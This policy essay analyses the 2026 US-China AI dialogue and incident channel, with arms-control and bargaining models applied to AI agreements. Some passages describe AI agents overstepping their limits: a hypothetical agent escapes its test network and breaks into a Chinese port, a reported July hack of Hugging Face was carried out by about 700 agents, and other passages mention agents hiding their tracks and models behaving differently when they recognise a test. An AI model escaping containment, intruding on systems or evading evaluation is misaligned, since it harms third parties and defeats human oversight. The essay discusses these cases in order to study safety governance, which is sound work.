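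Neither government explained publicly why the talks stalled. The summaries suggest that the two sides came to discuss different things. Beijing's main grievance was losing access to American chips, and it had little to gain from easing Washington's worries about misuse while the chip controls stayed in place. Six months later the two presidents affirmed human control of nuclear weapons, but they did so in one sentence at a summit, without another round of talks. In January 2025 Trump canceled Biden's main executive order on AI, and the tariff dispute then took up most of the year.

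### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Relations over AI then worsened. On September 8, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

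Twelve days later Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Bessent called the talks on trade and AI successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of trade talks and said the two men had held the first AI dialogue within those talks. It also listed tariff cuts and the extension of the truce among the subjects.

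Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. The next day, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), reported him as saying that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

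Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday, September 25, and late that night the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table shows the White House wording, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), beside the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

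| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
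| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout. If a fairly ordinary AI system caused trouble, an official who did not want to report it could say that it was not a "super intelligence" incident. The difference in wording may not matter, though, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

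Trump agreed to the alert system but said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

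The American lead in AI has been shrinking, at least on public tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15% behind their American rivals early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These figures exclude the stronger models that American companies have not released. Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up.

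Both governments therefore refuse limits, one to protect its lead and the other to catch up. Warnings and technical discussions are easier for both to accept because they don't slow either side down.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. It was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

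Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua reported Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. In the same account, Trump mentioned "super intelligence" together with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were positive, at least at a minimal level. When asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish version of a Reuters report. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

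It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting mentions neither a round nor the incident channel. On November 24 Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Bessent was in Shenzhen, and the White House may count what the two sides said there as the exchange it had promised by November. But neither government has published a participant list, an agenda or a result for a separate meeting on AI.

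The last AI exchange with known participants was therefore on September 20. The Chinese commerce ministry named only two participants, Bessent and He, as their countries' leads. Neither runs an agency that monitors AI systems.

### What the two governments have left open

The United States and China have firmly committed only to a dialogue and a channel. Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. He said only that he expected them to exchange testing practices, which is weaker than a commitment.

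Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The public statements also leave open who would staff it and what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has announced a duty to warn the other, a deadline for warning or a duty to answer. They have not agreed to slow AI development or hold back any model. The 1972 naval agreement, by contrast, named the attachés who would receive complaints and listed much of the conduct that would justify a complaint.

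Chinese commentators have asked for more detail than American ones. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very short in September and the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. It calls for a shared definition of major risk and for rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what they must share, and what happens if they don't. It argues that without reports, nobody can build up the cases needed to understand how these risks develop.

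At the Brookings Institution in October, the American researcher Kyle Chan suggested the opposite order. He would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards and guidelines.

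The Chinese commentary may reflect a real wish for a stronger channel, though Beijing's record with military hotlines gives reason for doubt. China would probably also benefit more than the United States from strict reporting rules, at least for now. About 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July hack of Hugging Face, the most serious incident that Lim and Kok describe. If American companies keep running the most capable agents, Beijing would receive more warnings than it sent. Chan's approach puts less of a burden on Washington, but a government that chooses what to share can leave out the worst incidents.

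### An AI agent breaks into a port

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's ability to find security flaws. The agent gets out of its test network and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The company tells Washington, which has to decide whether to warn Beijing.

A useful warning would identify the port's affected computers and the flaw that the agent used. It would also reveal that an American model can do this, that the company's safeguards failed, and perhaps how long these problems had been known. American intelligence agencies might have wanted to keep the flaw secret for their own use.

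Beijing could use the information to disconnect the affected computers, fix the flaw and check other ports. It would also know that Washington was calling the break-in an accident, which might stop it from retaliating. But it could use the flaw to attack others before they fixed it, publicize the failure, or raise it in the tariff talks.

If Washington says nothing and nobody finds out, it avoids all these losses. If it says nothing and Beijing traces the break-in to the United States, Beijing may conclude that Washington ordered the attack or tried to hide it. In the table, Washington loses 40 if it is caught after staying silent. If it warns Beijing, it loses 10 in quiet times but 20 during a trade dispute, because Beijing can use the admission in the negotiations.

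| Chance that Beijing traces the break-in itself | Expected cost of silence | Choice in quiet times | Choice during a trade dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 40% | 16 | Warns | Stays silent |
| 70% | 28 | Warns | Warns |

These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Suppose an early warning would cut the damage at the port from 100 to 30 and Washington would lose at most 20 by giving it. The two countries together would always be better off with the warning, but China would get the benefit and the United States would bear the loss. An agent that hides its tracks well lowers the chance of discovery, so Washington would have the least reason to report some of the most worrying incidents.

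Chan's selective sharing would help here because Washington could tell Beijing which computers to disconnect without describing the model. Reciprocity would also help if Washington feared that Beijing would stop sending its own warnings. But neither would help if the company didn't tell Washington. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was the missing element. He thought the notification system was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively.

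Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He said the system could be the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that the two countries needed only to admit that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. That is the strongest argument for the channel, but it still requires some trust, because a government that had ordered an attack could call and blame a runaway AI.

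Even so, a channel can make intentions clearer. Suppose Beijing finds the intrusion and initially puts the chance that Washington ordered it at 20%. It expects Washington to call after 60% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of deliberate attacks. Beijing's estimate then falls to about 11% if Washington calls and rises to about 30% if it doesn't. Without a channel, Beijing could infer very little from Washington's silence.

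The lower figure depends on Beijing believing that Washington usually reports accidents. Beijing also learns little from silence unless an incident is clearly defined, because Washington could otherwise say later that the break-in seemed too minor to report. A government that wants to keep its rival guessing about intrusions can therefore join the channel and resist a definition. The lack of a reporting threshold does not show that either government is doing this, since officials had only days to settle the text, but both could benefit from never adding one.

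### Testing models before release

A warning comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri therefore argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and says that an idea that is now American policy is an obstacle to this.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the two countries could hold technical exchanges without agreeing to binding limits. At the Brookings event he suggested they compare methods for testing whether a model might escape human control, building test environments that can contain it, and evaluating models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Engineers on both sides need these methods, and a country can share a better test without sharing the model. He expected the best near-term result to be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

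Sharing safety methods carries risks. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, safer technology can lead a trailing player to take more risk. Detailed tests for dangerous abilities could also show a rival which abilities to develop. Neither problem applies much to methods for containing a model during testing, so these would be a sensible place to start.

### Running AI talks through trade officials

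Trade gives senior officials in the AI dialogue a reason to keep meeting, which the Geneva talks lacked. Geneva produced one meeting, whereas the September session was the eighth round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges during those trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. He Lifeng and Bessent can also take a problem directly to their presidents. Chan thought the dialogue's official backing from the top in China mattered a great deal, even if the dialogue achieved little at first.

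Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the subtitle of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". They work for, or with, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, and published the piece just before the White House released the September text. The US–Soviet naval agreement supports their argument, because its yearly reviews continued after détente ended.

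But those reviews lasted partly because naval officers kept incidents away from diplomats who might have used them in bargaining. The AI dialogue began within a negotiation over tariffs, soybeans and minerals, which encourages linkage, where progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. Beijing has often suspended military contacts over Taiwan and other disputes. It could suspend the AI talks too and lose little, because it has gained little from them so far.

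The trade truce is fragile. If it came up for renewal every two months and had a 90% chance of surviving each time, it would have about a 53% chance of lasting a year. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as tests of the thaw. If the same officials handled both trade and AI warnings, a breakdown in the truce could close the AI channel when the two governments were most suspicious of each other. A trade dispute also gives each government more to lose by sending a warning, as in the port example.

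So far there is no clear sign that trade has held up the AI talks. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI. The November round may be delayed, but that could have many causes, including a crowded summit. For now, the greater risk may be that the two governments neglect the AI talks. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results and build trust. He had also told Lim and Kok that substantive AI talks would come only after the two countries trusted each other more.

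If Chen is right, the negotiators preparing for the December summit in Miami will probably agree on soybean trade before they decide who should answer the AI incident line.

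## Designing agreements for parties that gain from risk

Even a well-staffed incident line will not help if one government prefers to keep the other uninformed. A government might, for example, win concessions worth 20 a year by keeping its rivals guessing about what its AI systems might do, while running a 2% chance each year of an accident that would mean a loss of 500. The expected loss is 10 a year, so unpredictability is still worth 10 a year to it. A safety agreement would end both the accidents and the concessions, but it would also make the government's rivals more predictable, which is worth 8 a year to it. The government refuses the agreement because it gains more from staying unpredictable.

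| What changes | Value of staying unpredictable | Value of the agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 − 10 = 10 | 8 | Refuses |
| The government comes to believe an accident would cost 700 | 20 − 14 = 6 | 8 | Accepts |
| The other parties add a benefit worth 3 | 10 | 11 | Accepts |
| Its surprises win only 17 a year | 17 − 10 = 7 | 8 | Accepts |

The other parties can also sign without the government and accept the remaining danger. Choosing among these remedies is hard because outsiders cannot see how much the government gains from unpredictability. A government that wants a payment will exaggerate that gain, and one that merely distrusts inspectors may look much like one that gains.

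### What enemies can agree on

Schelling explained how to use danger as a threat, but he also helped write the classic case for reducing it. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin argued that enemies preparing to fight each other can still cooperate over their weapons because they share some interests. They wanted to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, and cut the cost of preparing for it. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) still uses these aims as its starting point.

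In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg doubts that the shared interest exists today. He argues that China and Russia are working against the kind of stability the United States wants because that stability preserves the status quo. He concludes that these opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible.

A government can sign an agreement without wanting stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and one side's advantage at once, and uses the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as its main example. Putin's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits is consistent with this, since those limits would have restrained the United States too.

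How much an agreement asks of its members matters too. In the early 1990s, several scholars found that states usually keep their treaties even though nobody punishes violations. They concluded that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means, and that consultation works better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose treaties they can easily keep. They compared these states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it switches to easier music.

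A treaty's depth can be measured by how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway. SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, roughly what both sides had planned. In one model of a tariff treaty, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

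The 1963 hotline, launch notifications and pledges of human control are all shallow agreements in this sense, so we can infer little from their good record about whether a deep agreement, such as a cap on AI training, would last. But a shallow agreement can still remove a danger that neither side exploits, as launch notifications do.

### Raising the felt cost of an accident

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that any government that understood this would accept a ban and help enforce the treaty out of fear for its own people's lives. They add that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies.

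MIRI's *The Coalition* supports this with wartime alliances between enemies. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against the Islamic State. In these cases, though, the allies could see their common enemy's army, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet and experts disagree about how dangerous it would be. The Chinese allies also resumed their civil war after Japan's defeat.

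The North Korean example also supports the opposite conclusion. North Korea's leaders understand that nuclear war would destroy them, and they still threaten it because other countries fear it too. If a public campaign about AI frightened everybody equally, the government in the opening example would put its accident cost at 700, but its rivals might raise their concessions from 20 to 25. Staying unpredictable would then be worth 25 − 14 = 11, and the government would refuse more firmly than before.

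Better knowledge of accidents should help most when the government that causes one suffers most of the harm and cannot use the danger as a threat. A lab leak at home is closer to this case than a standoff between drone fleets. Outsiders can also compare a government's stated fear of AI accidents with what it does on its own territory. If it skips cheap precautions that would not reduce its leverage, it is probably pretending to be afraid.

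### Paying for restraint

In the opening example, the other parties can win the government over for 3 a year. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stephen Stedman (2000) studied whether such payments work in civil wars. He defines spoilers as leaders and groups who think a peace threatens their power, world view or interests and who use violence to undermine it.

A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as security for its followers, and may settle once it has it. A greedy spoiler demands more when the risk of doing so is low and less when it is high. A total spoiler wants all the power and signs agreements only to gain an advantage. In Mozambique, the United Nations met costly demands from the rebel group RENAMO, which eventually disarmed and accepted losing an election. In Angola, outsiders kept offering Jonas Savimbi's movement a role in negotiations after he rejected an election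 result and, in 1992, resumed a war that killed about 300,000 more people.

Stedman found that mediators often offer rewards by default, without asking what kind of spoiler they face. The research service GSDRC, summarizing his work, warns of "a continued cycle of grievance and reward" unless mediators set limits. A greedy government would take the 3 and ask for 6 the next year. The other parties might even agree, if they would also lose hundreds in an accident.

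Peace talks in civil wars usually have an outside guardian, often the UN, that can reward one side and punish another. Nobody has that position between Washington and Beijing, so any payment has to be designed so that a party can't take it and go on as before. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, explains why money does this badly. If the leader in a technology race pays the laggard a lump sum to drop out, the laggard can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, it can stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal.

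Some researchers find that sharing research can work where money fails, because the party that is behind keeps up and can always return to the race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of this restraint.

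When the prize for winning is large and smaller advances are also valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. The best Chinese public models are now so close to American ones that Washington may have too little to offer. An American government that accuses Chinese companies of copying its models is also unlikely to give Beijing its research. And a laggard that wanted to stay unpredictable could accept the shared research while running a secret project. Stafford and Trager find, however, that the bargain can still work when monitoring is imperfect.

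### Why a lasting agreement takes longer to reach

Payments also give the parties something to haggle over. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with the idea that rivals must weigh the shared benefits of a deal against each side's wish for the best terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted political scientists' argument that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish cheating later. But he added that a long future also makes each side hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for years.

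Suppose a government can sign an agreement today on terms worth 4 a year, or refuse for a year and then have an even chance of getting either terms worth 6 a year or the original terms. The agreement ends on the same fixed date either way. If that date is three years away, waiting loses the government 4 this year and gains it an average of 1 in each of the remaining two years, so it signs now. If the date is 20 years away, waiting loses it the same 4 but gains it an average total of 19, so it refuses.

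A government that gains from danger has even less reason to hurry, because waiting does it little harm. Shorter agreements would reduce the delay, but they can lead to new demands at each deadline, as the US–China trade truce did. The 1972 naval agreement, which was modest and renewed automatically, avoided both problems fairly well.

### Inspecting computing power

An agreement can also reduce what parties gain from surprise by revealing what each side is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Members would track AI chips and check how they are used. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the most dangerous AI development until it can proceed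 safely.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments refuse such monitoring even when an agreement would leave both sides better off. A state could prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who can find cheating also learn other things, such as where a base is easiest to attack. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state less safe, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

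In their model, a state considers arming in secret while its rival relies on spies. The state keeps a pact without inspections only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies detect a program that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit the pact creates, and so the most the rival can offer for honesty. *G* is the state's gain from succeeding rather than being punished, *k* is the cost of the program, and δ is the weight the state gives to the next period.

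If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the right side is 6.2 and the left side is 1.8 + 7.2τ, so the spies would have to detect a program at least 61% of the time. If they detect it only 30% of the time, the pact fails. Inspectors could save the pact by raising the detection rate to 70%, but the rival would have to give the state about 9 of the 10 units of benefit to keep it from cheating. With so little left for itself, the rival would be tempted to attack if its inspectors found even a small weakness.

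Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed the weaknesses of its armed forces. Governments did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count from outside, but some still cheated. Downs and his colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers, each with a limit of 33,000 tons, weighed closer to 36,000.

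Satellites can spot large data centers, as they can those warships, but the building does not show whether the chips inside are running a shopping website or training a model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the uses apart would also see company secrets, and perhaps military ones.

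A party that wants to stay unpredictable would let outsiders count its largest data centers but refuse to show what it uses them for. It could also develop methods that need fewer chips. A cap on computing power would still limit how big a surprise could be, but the party could surprise its rivals while staying within the cap.

Narrower inspections might at least show why a government refuses to be inspected. If a device reported only whether a site had kept the rules, a government that mainly feared spying would have less reason to object, so continued refusal would suggest that it wanted to stay unpredictable. But the government might also refuse because it believed the device had a back door, as Chinese regulators believed of Nvidia's chips.

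### Notices and joint approvals

An AI agreement could require governments to announce large training runs or risky tests in advance, as they announce missile launches. A party that wanted to keep its activities unpredictable would announce them late, describe them vaguely or call a dangerous test routine. Missile notifications still work when a party does this because radars and satellites can detect an unannounced launch. Nobody can reliably detect an unannounced training run from outside, so a duty to announce one would depend on the monitoring of computing power that governments find hardest to accept.

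Notice of tests that could spill over into another country's networks would be an easier starting point, because that country may detect a test the other side failed to announce. A government whose advantage lies in the strength of its models would also lose little by giving notice, since it need not disclose how strong they are.

A pre-deployment agreement would go further by committing governments not to use a very advanced system until its developers could show that it was safe. Governments would also settle in advance which uses were acceptable. They would probably agree easily on medical research but not on weapons research, and much of physics falls in between.

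A party that wanted to keep its options open would exploit an agreement that covered only "deployment". It could keep an AI system inside its laboratory and use it to design a better one, which may be the step its rivals fear most. The agreement would need to cover the start of a large training run and internal use as well.

One way to enforce that would be to require both governments' approval before a run could begin, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to launch them. This might prevent surprises by making secret use of the approved facilities difficult, but it would also give each government a veto over the other's AI industry, and with it strong leverage in unrelated disputes. Beijing could withhold approval until Washington cut a tariff, and Washington could do the same over rare earths.

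### A leader that ties its own hands

A government may also stay unpredictable, or threaten sabotage, because it fears what a rival will do once that rival is far ahead. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. They argue that this reassurance would benefit the United States, since a frightened rival might otherwise start a war to stop American AI development.

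Promises are easy to make, so a peaceful government may need costly signals to show its intentions, but many of those would not work either. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating the world and lose 30 in a preventive war. A peaceful government gives up 20 on a gesture of goodwill to avoid the war. The aggressive one would give up the same 20, avoid the war and then gain its 100, so a rival could not use the gesture to tell them apart. Public promises would do little better. Other countries could not enforce them against a dominant United States, as Delaney observed, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy.

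A deposit that the government would lose only if it broke its word could work, but the deposit would have to be worth at least the 100 that domination would bring. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If Washington attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit that seems large today may be trivial to a country that has grown rich through AI, and a country strong enough to dominate others might take its chips back by force.

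They also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would disable key American assets if the United States struck first. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained a political version of this mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine that disabled a country's assets automatically would have the same weakness as Kahn's doomsday machine, on a smaller scale. A false alarm could disable an innocent country's defenses, and an enemy would have a reason to cause one.

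Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such measures today. A White House that valued its freedom to act unpredictably would probably choose steps that it or a later president could reverse, such as warmer diplomacy or instructions to AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Requiring Congress to approve a first strike would be harder to undo, but several recent bills to strengthen Congress's war powers have failed.

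They also argue, more hopefully, that a rival doesn't need to be certain of its safety to hold back from attacking. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI could bring dominance, a 40% chance that the United States would get there, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival counts losing its independence as 300 units of harm and a preventive war as 25, the combined 10% chance gives it an expected loss of 30 from waiting, so it attacks. If modest reassurances lower the chance that Washington would use its dominance this way from 50% to 35%, the expected loss falls to 21 and the rival waits. Reversible measures could therefore matter if the rival is close to the threshold for attacking, though they would do little for one that is already convinced of American hostility.

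They also warn that a country that becomes good at binding itself may invite demands for further commitments. A government that doesn't want to frighten anyone may therefore still avoid firm commitments, so that rivals don't expect it to bind itself whenever they press.

### Going ahead without the holdout

In what Stedman calls the "departing-train" strategy, mediators announce that the peace process will continue on schedule whether or not the spoiler joins. This can work well for ordinary accidents. If five countries each had a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the total risk would be about 9.6%. If four of them signed an agreement that eliminated their risk, the total would fall to 2%. The holdout would lose the benefits of membership and might win fewer concessions from rivals who had agreed to resist its demands together.

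An agreement fails if one country that stays out can endanger everyone with a technology the members have given up. That country may even gain more from the technology, because it no longer has competitors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement sets out escalating responses. Members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop superintelligence projects elsewhere. They may impose sanctions, freeze assets and, if nothing else works, carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against the facilities.

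The threat would resemble MAIM's, except that the members would accept the limits themselves, which would make their motives easier to trust. This might still not persuade a nuclear-armed holdout. A leader who already used fear of war to win concessions could do the same in this new crisis, and some members might make concessions to avoid it.

Pressure on one holdout may also help another. In Rwanda in 1994, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to make President Juvénal Habyarimana carry out a peace agreement. Stedman found that the threat put pressure on Habyarimana but emboldened extremists outside the agreement, who went on to commit genocide. In AI, sanctions that slowed a careful laggard could help a reckless one get ahead.

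A joint project offers holdouts benefits for joining as well as penalties for staying out. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for such a project to build artificial general intelligence. Other countries would use inducements and threats to get the United States to join, but it would still control most of what happened. Forethought therefore thinks the threats might not need to be very credible. This makes sense if the demands really are small. If joining meant a loss of 2 for the United States and the threatened punishment meant a loss of 100, even a 3% chance that the threat was real would make joining the better choice.

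Conversely, a project so favorable to Washington may not reassure Beijing. A party that wanted to keep its options open could also join and stall. Stedman says spoilers inside an agreement comply enough to convince others of their goodwill while keeping their strength. In a joint AI project, such a member would send scientists, learn what it could, and leave when it was ready to compete. The project would survive this better if the chips stayed at shared sites and members released results in stages, but the departing member would still keep what its scientists had learned.

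### Ambiguity worth keeping

Some unpredictability prevents conflict, and an agreement that removed it could make conflict more likely. The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, in order to make Beijing hesitate to attack and Taipei hesitate to declare independence. A firm American promise to fight or to stay out could encourage one of them to act. Similar reasoning supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to leave some red lines ambiguous.

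A government that keeps its capabilities ambiguous cannot choose which rivals will be uncertain about them. Saddam Hussein told the FBI in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Uncertainty about his weapons may have helped deter Iran, but it also contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

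An agreement can let governments stay vague about their intentions while requiring them to report events precisely. Washington could keep refusing to say whether it would defend Taiwan, for example, but still tell Beijing within minutes if a drone approaching the Chinese coast lost contact with its operators. Such a rule would take little from a government that gains only from doubt about its intentions, but a good deal from one that gains from dangerous encounters, as Washington says China does when its pilots fly too close. That government would probably refuse the rule, or sign it and respond slowly to calls.
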